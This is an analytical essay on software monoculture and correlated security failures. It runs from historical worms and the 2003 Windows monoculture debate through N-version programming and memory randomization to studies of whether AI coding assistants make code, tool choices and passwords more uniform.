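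| Code Red, 2001 | over 359,000 | About a month |
| Slammer, 2003 | at least 75,000 | About six months |
| Witty, 2004 | about 12,000 | One day |
| Conficker, 2008 | 9 to 15 million | Under a month |
| WannaCry, 2017 | over 200,000 | About two months |
| CrowdStrike, 2024 | 8.5 million | The update was the cause |

The health service had ample warning of WannaCry. The National Audit Office's *Investigation WannaCry cyber attack and the NHS* records that the health service's technology agency issued critical alerts in March and April 2017 telling organisations to update their systems. Microsoft had released the relevant updates in March, according to the law firm Penningtons' analysis, *The National Audit Office investigation into the Wannacry ransomware attack*. The Herald reported that the agency had also inspected security at 88 of the 236 trusts before the attack and that none passed,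 but the agency had no power to make them act.

Owners delayed repairs for many reasons. Some did not know they had the flawed software. Slammer's flaw was also in a small version of Microsoft's database that other programs installed, so a person could have it without choosing to install a database. The variety of machines and software also slowed repairs. After the Morris worm, one computer maker told GAO that it had to prepare about 12 corrections for a single flaw because it sold several types of machine with several versions of Unix.

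Shannon and Moore concluded from Witty that security can't depend on users installing corrections in time. That is a fair conclusion, since even careful owners had only one day to do so. Code Red is more encouraging. The worm was designed to stop spreading at the end of 19 July, and it started again on 1 August. Its initial infection rate, K, had fallen from 1.8 to 0.7 per hour. Since the code was the same, Staniford and colleagues inferred that less than 40% as many machines were vulnerable as before. In less than two weeks of publicity, many owners who had not acted on the previous month's warnings had installed the correction.

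Automatic updates now close many of these gaps without any effort from the owner. They can also spread a supplier's mistake, as when a faulty CrowdStrike update reached millions of machines before anyone could stop it. A supplier can reduce that danger by releasing updates in stages, but this leaves some customers exposed to attackers for longer.

### What assistant-written code has in common with these machines

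To spread fast, a worm needs an identical flaw on many machines, a direct route to those machines, and a way to use each victim to attack the next. Code that people write on an assistant's advice may meet only some of these conditions.

Slammer's packet worked unchanged on every vulnerable machine because they all had an identical flaw. Login pages that lack a lockout can still have different addresses and form fields, so an attack written for one may fail on another. Even a difference between two versions of Windows can stop a worm, as happened with Code Red II. The secret key that Invicti found repeated across generated applications is closer to Slammer's case, because a known key works the same way however much the rest of the code differs. Variation in the code may protect less than it used to, because an attacker can now ask a language model to adapt the attack to each site.

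Worms have a direct route to public websites, which are designed to be reachable. These sites may be harder to shield than Slammer's targets were. Networks could block Slammer because it used a channel that carried little other internet traffic. Moore and colleagues warned that blocking a worm in ordinary web traffic the same way could do more harm than the worm. But much of what people build with assistants is not exposed to the internet. A script that sorts files on one laptop may contain a serious flaw that no outsider can reach.

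**Automatic spread** is the feature that assistant-written code is most likely to lack. A worm must be able to run its own program on the victim's machine. Some web flaws allow this, such as when a site runs files that visitors upload. But a missing lockout usually gives an attacker one customer's account, which doesn't help in attacking the next site. Searching for websites at random addresses also works poorly, because many sites can share one address and the newer addressing system has far too many addresses to try. Recent worms in software package registries avoid this problem by spreading through developers' accounts.

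However, an attacker may not need a worm. One machine that tries 4,000 addresses per second, Slammer's average, would get through all 4.3 billion in about 12 days. Worms had to be fast to infect machines before their owners responded, but the owners of Slammer's targets had already left the flaw open for six months. If thousands of websites have a flaw that came from the same advice, and no supplier exists to announce a correction, an attacker can work through a list of them slowly. The damage would then build up over weeks instead of minutes. That would give defenders a chance to notice the pattern and warn others, if somebody connects break-ins at firms that share no software supplier.

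## Does diversity protect, and what does it cost?

A worm can take over only the machines that have the flaw it exploits, so one possible defence is for people to run different software. In September 2003, eight months after Slammer, seven security experts proposed making this government policy. Their concern was Microsoft Windows, but much of the debate that followed applies to any widely shared source of flaws.

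### The 2003 report

*CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003) distinguishes between redundancy and diversity as ways to keep a service running when parts of it fail. Redundancy means having spare copies, such as a backup generator or a second database server. Spares work well against random faults, because a disk wearing out in one machine doesn't affect the disk in the next. They do little against an attack on a flaw that every copy has. Defending against such an attack requires diversity, which means using systems that differ from each other.

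The report warned mainly of "cascade failure," in which each captured machine goes on to attack others. Its evidence that Windows made this likely was market share, which one estimate put at 94% of consumer operating systems sold in the United States in 2002 and another put at more than 97% overall.

Geer and colleagues also complained that Windows had too many flaws. Using the rule of thumb that complexity grows with the square of the amount of code, they estimated that Microsoft's operating systems, which had four to six times as much code as competing ones, had 15 to 35 times as many flaws. This complaint is separate from the one about market share, which concerns r, the correlation between failures among the 1,000 firms. A better-written Windows would have lowered p, the chance that any one firm fails, without changing r.

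"CyberInsecurity: The Cost of Monopoly" proposed that governments allow no operating system to run on more than 50% of the machines in a critical industry or in government. To make it easier for customers to leave Windows, Microsoft would have to publish how the main parts of Windows and Office connect to other software. Microsoft might also have to offer equally good versions of Office for Linux and Mac before releasing a new one for Windows. The paper argued that splitting Microsoft into an operating-system company and an applications company would do little good, because it would create two monopolies.

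The report overstated the benefit of the 50% limit when it claimed that the limit "would moot monoculture risk". Halving the number of Slammer's targets would have given defenders only about two more minutes. Two years after the report, Geer's *monoculture on the back of the envelope* cited work by Sean Gorman at George Mason University that found a sharp turn for the worse once a single platform reaches 43% of the machines in communication, which is below the 50% limit.

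The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group that had campaigned against Microsoft's dominance during the US antitrust case, published the report. The association said the authors had reached their conclusions independently. The report had little effect on what people bought. Geer wrote in 2005 that there had been no great rush to diversify, and that the Department of Homeland Security had ended up with more than 200,000 desktop computers, all running Microsoft software. eWeek's *Beware the Windows Monoculture* says that Geer probably lost his job at the security company @Stake because of the report.

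### The replies

Marcus Ranum, another security expert, was the best-known critic. In *Re*, a message to a firewall mailing list, Ranum (2005) called the idea of a software monoculture "ridiculous" and warned that the cost of running computers rises sharply as they become more varied. The research firm Securosis later listed some of his other arguments: owners install fixes at different times, many networks are only loosely connected to each other, comparisons with living things are poor guides to software, and attackers had broken into systems every week for 15 years without stopping the internet.

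Bruce Schneier, who wrote the 2003 report with six others, came to accept much of this. He and Ranum revisited the debate in 2010. In *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture*, Schneier listed three faults in the original analysis but still considered monoculture dangerous.

The first fault was to treat machines with the same software as identical, when their firewalls, settings, antivirus programs and networks differ. Schneier's example was the Storm worm, which affected between 1 and 10 million of more than a billion possible victims, or at most 1%. Most of the earlier outbreaks fit his point, with Witty as the main exception. Such differences protect machines only if they affect whether the attack succeeds.

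His second criticism was that a company running half its machines on Windows and half on Linux would need more expertise, though not twice as much. He considered a single system set up by experts safer than two set up by people who know each less well. Others had objected to the cost of diversity from the start. In a 2003 exchange with Geer in *Monoculture*, Dave Aucsmith noted that airlines standardise their fleets to save on purchase and maintenance, rather than buying as many types of aircraft as possible in case a design fault grounds one. Continental Airlines had to make the same decision about its computers after Slammer disrupted its operations. In eWeek's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia*, Andre Gold, its head of information security, said that the choice between diversifying and securing what it had "came down to economics".

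The cost of running several systems side by side is a strong argument against diversity within a single organisation, but systemic risk is about many organisations. A thousand firms could each run one system and still differ from each other, and none would have to train its staff twice. Firms do have reasons to choose the same system, such as easier hiring and compatible files, but these are weaker objections to diversity than the cost of running several.

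Schneier's third criticism was that having only a few alternatives adds little protection. South American farmers traditionally grew hundreds of varieties of potato, while a company can realistically choose between two or three operating systems. Networks also need some uniformity, because computers that don't follow the same standards can't communicate.

Other critics doubted that market share explained the worms at all. In ADTmag's *Questioning the Monoculture Argument*, Mike Gunderloy pointed out that the Apache web server ran more websites than Microsoft's and had not suffered comparable worms. He blamed the worms on poor code and the number of skilled people who disliked Microsoft. An analyst quoted in Internet News' *Diversity Not the Answer to Monoculture Computing* expected attackers to follow users to whatever became popular. That is probably right, but it doesn't refute the case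 for variety, because each successful attack reaches fewer people if attackers have to divide their time among several systems.

The next few years did not settle the matter. eWeek observed that the "massive, cascading failures" predicted in 2003 had not quite happened, but it also quoted Geer's estimate that attackers had some control over 15% of all computers. That estimate should have been 1.5%. Geer multiplied 30,000 newly captured machines a day by 100 days, which gives 3 million, and compared the result with 200 million PCs.

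### An intruder who needs only one way in

Halvar Flake, who wrote software that exploits security flaws, argued that variety would make his work easier. *Thoughts on Monoculture* (2005) quotes his example of an organisation that keeps copies of a valuable file, such as a program's source code, on a few of its computers. If all the computers run the same operating system, a thief needs an attack on that particular system, but if they run several, the thief can use an attack on any system that stores a copy.

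According to the post that quotes him, he picked the goal that suits his conclusion. Variety makes it harder to keep the file secret, but it helps keep the file available, because a worm that wipes every machine of one type leaves the copies on the others.

Both can be right. Suppose an organisation divides its machines equally among four systems, and an attacker has a 0.1 chance of breaking each system in a given year. If the four chances are independent, the attacker breaks all four with probability 0.1⁴, or 0.0001, compared with 0.1 when every machine runs the same system. But the chance of breaking at least one is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 0.34. Flake's thief therefore succeeds more than three times as often, while the loss of every machine becomes a thousand times less likely. On average, the organisation loses 10% of its machines in both cases.

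The table adds some of the critics' objections to this example.

| Arrangement | All machines lost | At least one system broken | Average share lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One system | 0.1 | 0.1 | 10% |
| Two independent systems | 0.01 | 0.19 | 10% |
| Four independent systems | 0.0001 | 0.34 | 10% |
| Four systems, each less well run (0.15) | 0.0005 | 0.48 | 15% |
| Four systems with some flaws in common | 0.02 | 0.30 | 10% |

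Adding a second system makes an organisation ten times less likely to lose all its machines, so Schneier's remark that two systems are little better than one seems too harsh here. But an organisation with two systems has an 18% chance of losing exactly half its machines, which for a hospital may be almost as bad.

The fourth row quantifies the drawback of diversity, assuming that staff who have to look after four systems run each of them less well. The organisation then suffers more in an average year, and a thief has nearly an even chance of succeeding, but the organisation is still far less likely to lose everything.

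In the last row, each system still has a 0.1 chance of falling, but 0.02 of that comes from a flaw that all four share. The shared flaw makes total loss about 200 times as likely as with four independent systems. Almost all of the protection against disaster depends on the systems having different flaws. Adding more systems can't bring the risk of total loss below 0.02, though that is still a fifth of the risk with one system.

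Flake's argument also assumes that a thief who breaks into one machine does not get access to the others. Geer calculated the risk in the opposite case, where a company's machines are identical and have no internal barriers between them, so one infection spreads to them all. If each of y users has a chance x of letting an infection in, the probability that the whole company is infected is the probability that at least one user lets it in, or 1 − (1 − x)^y. For a company of 5,000 users, that reaches 50% when x is only about 1 in 7,200.

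Cowan (2003), in *Re*, another mailing-list message, compared the attacker's effort with the defender's, instead of comparing probabilities. He argued that two different systems take somewhat less than twice the work of one to break, because some design mistakes occur in both, and somewhat more than twice the work to run, because they also have to work together. He accepted that variety helps against random faults, but thought the money was better spent on ordinary good practice when protecting one particular resource from an intelligent attacker. His comparison leaves out time. Owners may notice the first break-in and respond before the attacker has finished preparing the second.

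### Do separately written programs fail separately?

Engineers have already tested whether different software has different faults. In a method called N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, all the versions run on the same input, and the system uses the majority's answer. If each version fails on one input in a thousand and the failures are independent, any two versions will both fail on one input in a million.

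In their classic 1986 study, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson tested this assumption by giving the same specification to 27 students at two American universities. Each student wrote a program that takes simulated radar readings and decides whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. The students could not discuss the work with each other, but they could consult any reference books. Knight and Leveson reasoned that separate companies might also rely on the same books.

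Every program first had to pass 200 random tests. Each student got a different set so that the tests would not filter out the same mistakes from every program. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs and compared the results with those of a program they trusted.

Of the students' 27 programs, six never failed and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. If the failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed on the same input about 127 times, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), but this happened 1,255 times. On each of two inputs, eight programs failed.

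About half of the faults affected two or more programs. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is valid in exact mathematics but can go wrong when a computer rounds its numbers. More than one student forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees, as well as when it is zero. Neither mistake came from the specification. In the researchers' first analysis, every shared fault appeared at both universities, so a particular teacher was not the cause either. The most experienced real-time programmer in the group made several of the shared mistakes.

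People may go wrong in the same places because some parts of a problem are harder than others. Testing may also catch individual slips, such as a mistyped variable, more easily than shared misunderstandings. If so, finished software has a larger proportion of shared faults than first drafts do.

The published failure counts also support a more favourable reading of the experiment, which people often cite as proof that variety doesn't work. The next table gives the average over every possible group of three programs, counting a vote as wrong when at least two fail.

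| Arrangement | Failures per million inputs |
|---|---|
| One program, on average | about 700 |
| Vote among three programs, as measured | about 37 |
| Vote among three programs, if failures were independent | about 1 |

A vote among three programs was about 19 times as reliable as an average single program, but it would have been more than 600 times as reliable if the programs had failed independently. Part of the gain came from outvoting one bad program, which accounted for over half of all failures. An engineer who had picked one of the six programs that never failed would have done better than most of the votes, but could not have identified those six from the acceptance tests, because all 27 programs had passed.

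Engineers still disagree about whether such a gain justifies the cost. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, in *Modelling software design diversity*, found clear evidence of some improvement over a single version but no agreement on its size. Hatton (1997), in *N-version design versus one good version*, judged several versions cost-effective in the long run, especially where failure is expensive. But the blog post *N-Version Programming... For the nth Time* (2009) cites an article by Lui Sha, who, given a fixed budget, almost always preferred one carefully made program to three cheaper ones. AI has lowered the cost of writing the extra versions, though not necessarily the cost of maintaining them. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) repeated the experiment with AI-written programs and again found far more joint failures than would be expected if the programs failed independently.

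### How many flaws do operating systems share?

Knight and Leveson's programs had at most about 1,000 lines and were tested on random inputs, whereas operating systems have millions of lines and attackers choose their inputs. In *Analysis of operating system diversity for intrusion tolerance* (2013), Garcia, Bessani and colleagues looked for shared flaws in 11 operating systems from four families: Windows, Linux, Solaris and BSD (a branch of Unix). They used the US government's National Vulnerability Database, which lists the products that each known flaw affects, and sorted 2,270 flaws from 1994 to 2011 by hand.

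Most flaws affected few systems. The flaw counts for the 11 systems add up to 3,168, so the average flaw affected about 1.4 systems. Of the 55 possible pairs of systems, 11 had no flaw in common. That number rose to 21 when the researchers counted only flaws that an attacker could exploit over a network on a server with no optional applications.

The number of flaws two operating systems shared depended heavily on their ancestry. Windows 2000 and Windows 2003 shared many because the newer system reused much of the older one's code. Windows and the BSD systems shared very few. Linux distributions shared fewer with each other than the researchers expected, apparently because their makers customise the core of the system.

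Garcia and colleagues studied whether running different systems could protect a service that is spread across several machines and keeps giving correct answers as long as attackers control only a minority of them. With four machines, such a service can tolerate the loss of one. If all four run the same system, an attacker who finds one unknown flaw can use it on a second machine with almost no further effort. If the systems share no flaws, the attacker has to find a second one, and the owner may repair the first before that happens.

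This is better evidence for variety than the 1986 experiment, though it doesn't measure successful attacks. The counts could overstate how many attacks would work on more than one system, since two systems with the same flaw may still need different attack code. They could also understate it, because a database records only flaws that people have found and reported. A broader study by Rajnovic, which Garcia and colleagues describe, was less encouraging. It covered applications and other components as well as operating systems, and found that 21% of 2,356 security notices published between 2000 and 2010 concerned flaws in more than one vendor's products.

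The two bodies of evidence don't really conflict. Operating systems from different families contain separately written code, so a slip in one is unlikely to recur in the same place in another. The students also wrote their code separately, but many of their failures came from the same misunderstanding of geometry or arithmetic. Variety in code protects against flaws that depend on the details of the code, but much less against flaws that come from misunderstandings programmers share.

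### Variety without a second operating system

In 1997, Stephanie Forrest and colleagues at the University of New Mexico proposed using software tools to make each copy of a program slightly different inside, so that users could get variety without paying for several products. Garcia and colleagues note that Forrest's group suggested several such techniques but built only one, which varied the layout of the stack, the part of memory where a program keeps track of the task in progress.

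Randomizing memory layout was meant to protect against attacks on buffer overflows, the type of flaw that Code Red and Slammer exploited. A program with this flaw sets aside a fixed amount of memory for some input and fails to check that the input fits. An attacker sends too much, and the excess overwrites nearby memory, including the record of which instruction to run next. To take control, the attacker has to know where things are in memory. If every copy of a program has the same layout, one set of addresses works on all of them. If the layout is random, the attacker has to guess, and a wrong guess usually crashes the program instead of giving the attacker control.

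Operating-system makers later applied this idea to the main regions of a program's memory, in a technique called address-space randomization. Microsoft introduced it around the time of Windows Vista. Hundreds of millions of people could then keep using the same product while their machines differed in a way that mattered to attackers. Nobody had to learn a second system, so most of the objections about the burden of variety don't apply.

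The protection depends on how many memory layouts are possible. In 2004 Hovav Shacham and colleagues attacked a web server on a 32-bit Linux system where the relevant memory could start in any of 65,536 places, which is 16 random bits. The server restarted with the same layout after each failed guess, so the attack could try the places one by one. It succeeded after 216 seconds on average. Each additional bit doubles the time, so with 28 bits the same attack would take about ten days, and the longer series of crashes would be much easier to notice.

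A delay of 216 seconds would not save a server that an attacker is specifically targeting. It would hinder a worm more, because the delay applies to each new victim. Each machine infected by the Slammer worm initially found a new victim about every 12 seconds.

An attacker can also get around randomization without guessing, by using a second flaw that reveals where something is in memory. When randomization works, it turns an attempted takeover into a crash, which protects secrets but still interrupts the service. Garcia and colleagues describe a later design that restarts each machine from time to time with a new random version of its program, so that an attacker can't build on what earlier attempts revealed.

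Automatic randomization also protects only against attacks that depend on a program's internal layout. It does nothing for a login page with no lockout or a secret key reused across applications. These flaws are in the program's behavior, which randomization must preserve for the program to work properly.

### Which threats has diversity stopped?

Diversity protects most easily against accidental faults, particularly when someone compares the versions' results. Knight and Leveson describe two systems in use by the 1980s. On the Airbus A310, two separately written programs controlled the slats and flaps, and the system disconnected itself if they disagreed for too long, leaving the crew to use backup procedures. Swedish State Railways used two programs to control signals around Gothenburg and turned the lights red if the results differed. Neither system had to determine which program was right.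 A fault shared by both programs could still pass unnoticed, but any fault in only one would show up as a disagreement.

Variety among the websites of unconnected firms limits how many fail, but it doesn't reveal the flaw because nobody compares the sites in this way.

Variety has also limited attacks and accidents that depend on one product's code, including the Morris worm and the faulty CrowdStrike update. Operating-system families share few flaws, which suggests that variety would limit other failures of this kind too. In both incidents, machines of other types kept working but did not help the ones that failed. This is valuable when the working machines can take over, as in a network that carries traffic or a service with several copies. It helps a patient less if their own hospital has lost its records.

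Variety inside one organisation tends to make theft easier. Rich's *Thoughts on Diversity and False Diversity* (2010) gives the example of a web application that combines many programming languages and components. Breaking any one of them may expose the whole application, so each addition gives an attacker another way in. An application whose parts came from three AI assistants would have the same weakness if an attacker could exploit the worst mistake of any of them. Three firms that each used a different assistant would not have this problem, because a break-in at one would not open the other two.

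Diversity has protected least against mistakes that many programmers make independently. Securosis' *Ranum's Right, for the Wrong Reasons* (2010) argues that the common types of flaw, such as buffer overflows, occur in all software, so a world of small suppliers would have been about as easy to break into as one dominated by Microsoft. Attackers would have needed more time and effort for each system, which would have hindered a worm more than a patient thief. The missing lockout on the login pages is a mistake of this kind. Moving some of the firms to another model would not help if that model also omitted the lockout by default, as all five setups in the earlier test did.

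## Do assistants push people toward the same code and tools?

An assistant makes software more alike only if it gives similar answers to similar requests and people keep those answers. Models give similar answers most of all when the user leaves a choice open, but the evidence on whether finished work becomes more alike is more mixed.

### Which tools agents choose

Developers often ask a coding agent for a feature without naming a product that provides it. Ong and Vikati (2026) tested this situation in *What Claude Code Actually Chooses* by giving Claude Code 100 requests, such as "add user authentication", that named no tool. They used four small starter projects and three Claude models, ran everything three times, and reset the project after each request. This produced 2,430 responses, but the test was less varied than that number suggests because the same requests recur.

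Of the responses, 2,073 had one identifiable main choice. GitHub Actions, a service that tests and releases code automatically, got 94% of the picks in its category, and Stripe got 91% of the picks for payments. Redux, a well-known tool for managing data inside a web application, was never the main choice, although 23 responses mentioned it. Rewording a request usually left the choice unchanged, but the type of project mattered a lot. For hosting, Claude Code always picked Vercel for the two JavaScript web projects and usually picked Railway for the Python one.

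Amplifying reran the same requests on a newer model, Fable 5, in July 2026 and reported the results in *What Fable Actually Chooses*. The company, which ran both studies, sells private benchmarks to makers of developer tools, so it benefits if they believe that agents' choices decide which products succeed. This is more reason to be wary of its commercial conclusions than of its counts.

| Category | Leading tool in February | February, three models | July, Fable 5 |
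|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic testing and release | GitHub Actions | 94% | 100% |
| Payments | Stripe | 91% | 100% |
| Interface components | shadcn/ui | 90% | 52% |
| Hosting | Vercel | 77% | 50% |
| Error monitoring | Sentry | 63% | 47% |
| Email | Resend | 63% | 52% |
| Caching (keeping recent data at hand) | Redis | 42% | 21% |

GitHub Actions received all 55 picks in its category and Stripe received all 21 in its own, while most other leading products lost share. One reason is that Fable 5, the newer model, more often wrote the feature itself instead of using a product. Custom code made up 21.4% of its picks, up from 11% with the older Sonnet 4.5.

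Some choices were also more uniform within each project than the averages in the table suggest. Shadcn/ui fell from 90% to 52% overall, but Fable 5 picked it all 11 times in one project and picked a competitor, Mantine, all 10 times in the other. Developers with the same type of project would therefore still have received the same advice. That matters for the risk of a common failure, because similar projects are also likely to face similar attacks.

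These tests can't show whether Claude Code picks a tool such as Stripe because it suits the project or because it appears often in the training data. Either way, many projects end up depending on one company.

### Whether a rival agent chooses differently

Amplifying's *What Codex Actually Chooses (vs Claude Code)* (2026) compares OpenAI's agent with Anthropic's in 12 categories. The two agents had the same most common choice in seven categories, but in six of those it was custom code, and the study didn't compare the code itself. The only product that was the top choice of both agents was Grafana, for collecting logs.

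Claude Code and Codex differed most on which program should run a project's JavaScript. Claude Code picked Bun, which Anthropic owns, in 63% of responses, and Codex picked it in 13%. Based on the published shares, two Claude Code responses to this question would match 44% of the time and two Codex responses 32%, but one from each would match only 16%, so a second popular agent does add variety here. Codex also picked Statsig, an OpenAI-owned service for switching features on and off, in 27% of responses, while Claude Code never picked it. Amplifying cautions that differences in training data could also explain these gaps. If ownership does play a part, competition between Anthropic and OpenAI may keep some of their agents' defaults different.

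Older models from different makers were more alike. *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages* (Twist, Harman and colleagues, 2025) gave eight models, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 525 Python tasks and told them to use an outside library (ready-made code that a program can call). All eight had the same three favourites, led by NumPy, which does numerical calculations. NumPy appeared in responses to 192 of the 305 tasks whose reference solution did not use it.

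Each model used only 32 to 39 different libraries, which the researchers also thought was a bad sign. This is weak evidence, because the reference solutions to the same tasks used only 34. The models' repeated use of NumPy where other solutions worked without it is more convincing.

They then asked the models to start five projects for which Python is a poor choice, such as a fast trading platform. Python was still the most used language in 23 of the 40 combinations of model and project, and none of the models used Rust, a language designed for speed and safety. The researchers also asked which language would be best, and in only 7 of the 40 combinations did the model's top recommendation match the language it used. A developer who asks for a comparison first may get different advice from one who asks only for the program.

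Two other papers report repetition outside these tests. According to Burtch's summary, *Artificial Hivemind*, by Jiang and colleagues, finds that repeated answers from one model are similar in content, and so are answers from different models. *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models*, by Wu, Black and Chandrasekaran, raises related concerns about code. Neither paper shows that the similar answers end up in finished programs.

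### Passwords and keys that repeat

A good password has to be different for each person, so repetition is itself a flaw. In *Vibe Password Generation*, the security company Irregular asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a password 50 times, in a new conversation each time. One 16-character password came up 18 times. It contained capitals, digits and symbols, and standard strength checkers rated it excellent.

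Security experts measure a password's strength in bits, where each extra bit doubles the number of equally likely possibilities. A random password of that length would have about 98 bits. Irregular estimated that Claude's had about 27, or 134 million possibilities. Even that estimate is too high, because it treats each character as independent of the others, whereas Claude often repeated whole passwords. Fifty draws from 134 million equally likely passwords would almost never include a repeat.

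GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding leaked passwords, repeated the test on 40 models, having each generate 200 passwords. Only 35% of Claude Opus 4.6's passwords were unique, while models in the GPT-5 family never repeated one. But the GPT-5 passwords still followed patterns, and some short character strings appeared in passwords from models made by several companies.

Coding agents can avoid the problem by running a proper random-number program, and some do. Irregular found that Claude Code with Opus 4.6 typically ran such a program when asked to "generate" a password, but not when asked to "suggest" one. Many users won't ask for a password at all, because the agent creates one while setting up a database.

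Repeated secrets also appear in answers to quite different requests. Invicti varied the themes, frameworks and settings of the applications it generated, but the same secret key appeared repeatedly. Several models used that key, though each also had its own set of secrets it used often. The applications often had the same preset usernames and passwords too.

In real projects, such passwords seem to be rare so far. GitGuardian examined 34 million passwords that people had exposed in public code on GitHub between November 2025 and March 2026, and judged that models had generated about 28,000 of them, or roughly one in 1,200. The company concluded that the problem is not widespread. Its cautious method probably missed some, and it could not see passwords in private code. Still, the difference between the laboratory results and those from GitHub suggests that what a model repeats in tests won't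 necessarily end up in people's software.

### What happened to code on Kaggle

Burtch's study of Kaggle contests directly examines finished work: 61,565 public Python programs that 28,926 people submitted to 285 contests between 2019 and mid-2026. Everyone in a contest works on the same problem, which makes it easier to tell whether their solutions have become more alike.

He first looked at random numbers, which many of the programs use, for instance to divide data into two groups. A programmer can set a starting value, called a seed, so that the program makes the same random choices every time it runs. Almost any number works, but 42 was already popular as a joke from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*. When ChatGPT came out in November 2022, about two in five programs that set a seed used 42, and the share was growing by 0.3 percentage points a month. Growth then quickened to about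 1.2 points a month, and the share reached 91.9% in May 2026. Had the earlier trend continued, it would have been about 55%.

The use of 42 as a random seed also grew outside contests. In a sample of machine-learning projects on GitHub, it rose to more than 70% of the files that set a seed. On Kaggle, programs whose comments read more like a language model wrote them were more likely to use 42, even after Burtch controlled for author and contest.

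A shared seed does little harm in most contest programs. It would do more harm in a program that used the seed to create passwords or keys, since every copy would create the same ones. The first version of the Code Red worm had a similar problem because it used a fixed seed.

Burtch compared whole programs by wording and by approach, measuring each separately. His wording measure compares the names and commands in two programs and gives more weight to rare ones. For approach, he used a model built for code search, which turns each program into 1,024 numbers so that programs doing similar jobs get similar numbers. On both measures, a distance of zero means no difference. He checked both on 25 programs made to combine five methods with five ways of naming variables.

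| Pair of programs | Distance in wording | Distance in approach |
|---|---|---|
| Same method, different names | 0.75 | 0.03 |
| Different methods, same names | 0.10 | 0.27 |

The measures therefore picked up different things, as he intended. He then removed comments, hid the seeds, left out copied programs, and kept only each person's last entry before the deadline.

The average distance in wording between two programs in the same contest was steady at about 0.78 until ChatGPT came out, then began to fall by 0.0017 a month, which adds up to about 0.07 by mid-2026. The estimated change in the distance between their approaches was less than half as large and too small to distinguish from chance.

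Average distance can miss a loss of variety, because programs may stay equally far apart while differing in fewer ways. Burtch therefore also estimated the number of independent ways in which a contest's programs vary, known as the effective rank. If *p*ₖ is the share of the total variation that lies in direction *k*, the effective rank is

exp(−Σ *p*ₖ ln *p*ₖ)

The effective rank equals 30 if the variation is spread evenly over 30 directions, and 1 if all of it lies in one direction. The effective rank for wording was about 33 when ChatGPT was released and had dropped almost 7 below its earlier trend by mid-2026, but the effective rank for approach did not fall.

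This is good evidence that wording converged more than approach, but weaker evidence that approach didn't converge at all. The margin of error on the distance in approach includes a fall as fast as the one in wording. The effective rank gives firmer support, because its margin of error rules out a fall in approach of more than about an eighth of the fall in wording. However, contests with more AI-written comments had slightly more similar approaches, an effect about half as large as the one for wording.

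People who had competed before ChatGPT came out showed the same pattern, so an influx of beginners doesn't explain it.

### What people specify and what they leave to the model

Burtch also analyzed the parts of the wording separately. Programs became more alike in their variable names, the libraries they used, and the commands for loading data and drawing charts, but not in the commands that call machine-learning algorithms.

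His explanation is that people keep control of the choices they specify and converge on the ones they leave to the model. A contestant may ask for a particular algorithm but say nothing about the random seed or how to load the data. Since the algorithm largely determines who wins, contestants have a reason to think about it and try something their rivals haven't.

The same reasoning suggests that ordinary software could converge more than contest entries do. A small-business owner who asks for a login page gains nothing from an unusual one, and probably has no opinion on how it should store passwords. Burtch expects approaches to converge more in routine work, where people have little incentive to be different. He also notes that people may leave the approach to the model if they think it knows better, which seems more likely as models improve.

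Kaggle differs from ordinary work in other ways. Contestants chose to publish these programs, which may not resemble the ones they kept private. They can also read each other's published code, which pushes them towards similar solutions even without AI.

When an agent starts work on an existing project, many choices have already been made. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Twist and Zhang, 2025) examined 26,760 sets of changes that five coding agents had proposed to established public projects. Only 1.3% of them added a library that the project didn't already have. Altogether, the agents' code used 3,988 different outside libraries, far more than models have used on isolated tasks.

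The study does not compare the agents with human programmers, and a few libraries can dominate even when agents use many. React, a tool for building web pages, appeared in 36% of the JavaScript and TypeScript changes that used any outside library. But the agents may have been following the projects' earlier choices. If so, agents' defaults probably matter most when someone starts a new project, as in Amplifying's tests, and older software will probably change more slowly.

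Kaggle contests also hint at the harm similarity can do. During a contest, contestants see scores based on one set of data, but a hidden set decides the final ranking. A program that fits the first set too closely does worse on the hidden one. In 129 contests, Burtch found that severe drops across the whole field were about twice as common where the programs were most alike. The typical contest with similar programs did no worse than one with varied programs. Correlated failure would produce both results. But most of the differences in similarity came from the contests' subjects rather than from AI, so the findings don't show that assistants caused the drops.

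### When the model writes the tool itself

Custom code reduces dependence on shared libraries, some of which were already used far more than others. *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* (2026) counts about 840,000 JavaScript projects published as packages, but only about 393,000 projects that any other project has ever depended on. A flaw in a popular package can expose many programs. In Amplifying's July test, Fable 5 wrote its own cache in 16 of 28 cases, and a flaw in Redis wouldn't affect those 16.

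Custom code also spares the agent from choosing a library, which agents don't always do well. Singla, Çakar and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making*, examined 117,062 changes to the libraries that projects use. Agents picked a version with a publicly known flaw in 2.46% of cases. Overall, agents' changes slightly worsened security, while people's changes clearly improved it.

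The drawback is that no central maintainer can correct a mistake repeated in thousands of custom caches or login systems. Amplifying recorded only that the agent had written its own code, so it is unclear how similar that code is. It may have a good deal in common, since Kordonsky and colleagues found recurring weaknesses in generated programs.

Suppose 600 of the 1,000 firms use the same login library, and someone finds a serious flaw in it. All 600 are exposed at once, but the maintainers publish a fix, and a year later only 60 firms have not installed it. Now suppose the 600 firms have custom login code instead, and 30% of them share a weakness. Only 180 firms are exposed, but most of them may still be exposed a year later. These figures are invented, but they illustrate the trade-off between a large, short-lived danger and a smaller, lasting one.

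The risk of home-made code depends on the feature. A simple cache may need only a few dozen lines, and a fault in it will often just slow the program down or show old data. Login code protects everything behind it, and Fable 5 wrote its own in 64% of cases. In one of those cases, it did so because the outside service required an account that only a person could open. Amplifying considers a home-made cache fine but advises developers to take a second look at home-made login code.

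Some of this code may be temporary. In about a third of its custom builds, Fable 5 named a product that the developer could move to later, and it named Redis for all 16 caches. If developers follow that advice, they will eventually depend on the same product. The study did not follow any projects to see whether they switched.

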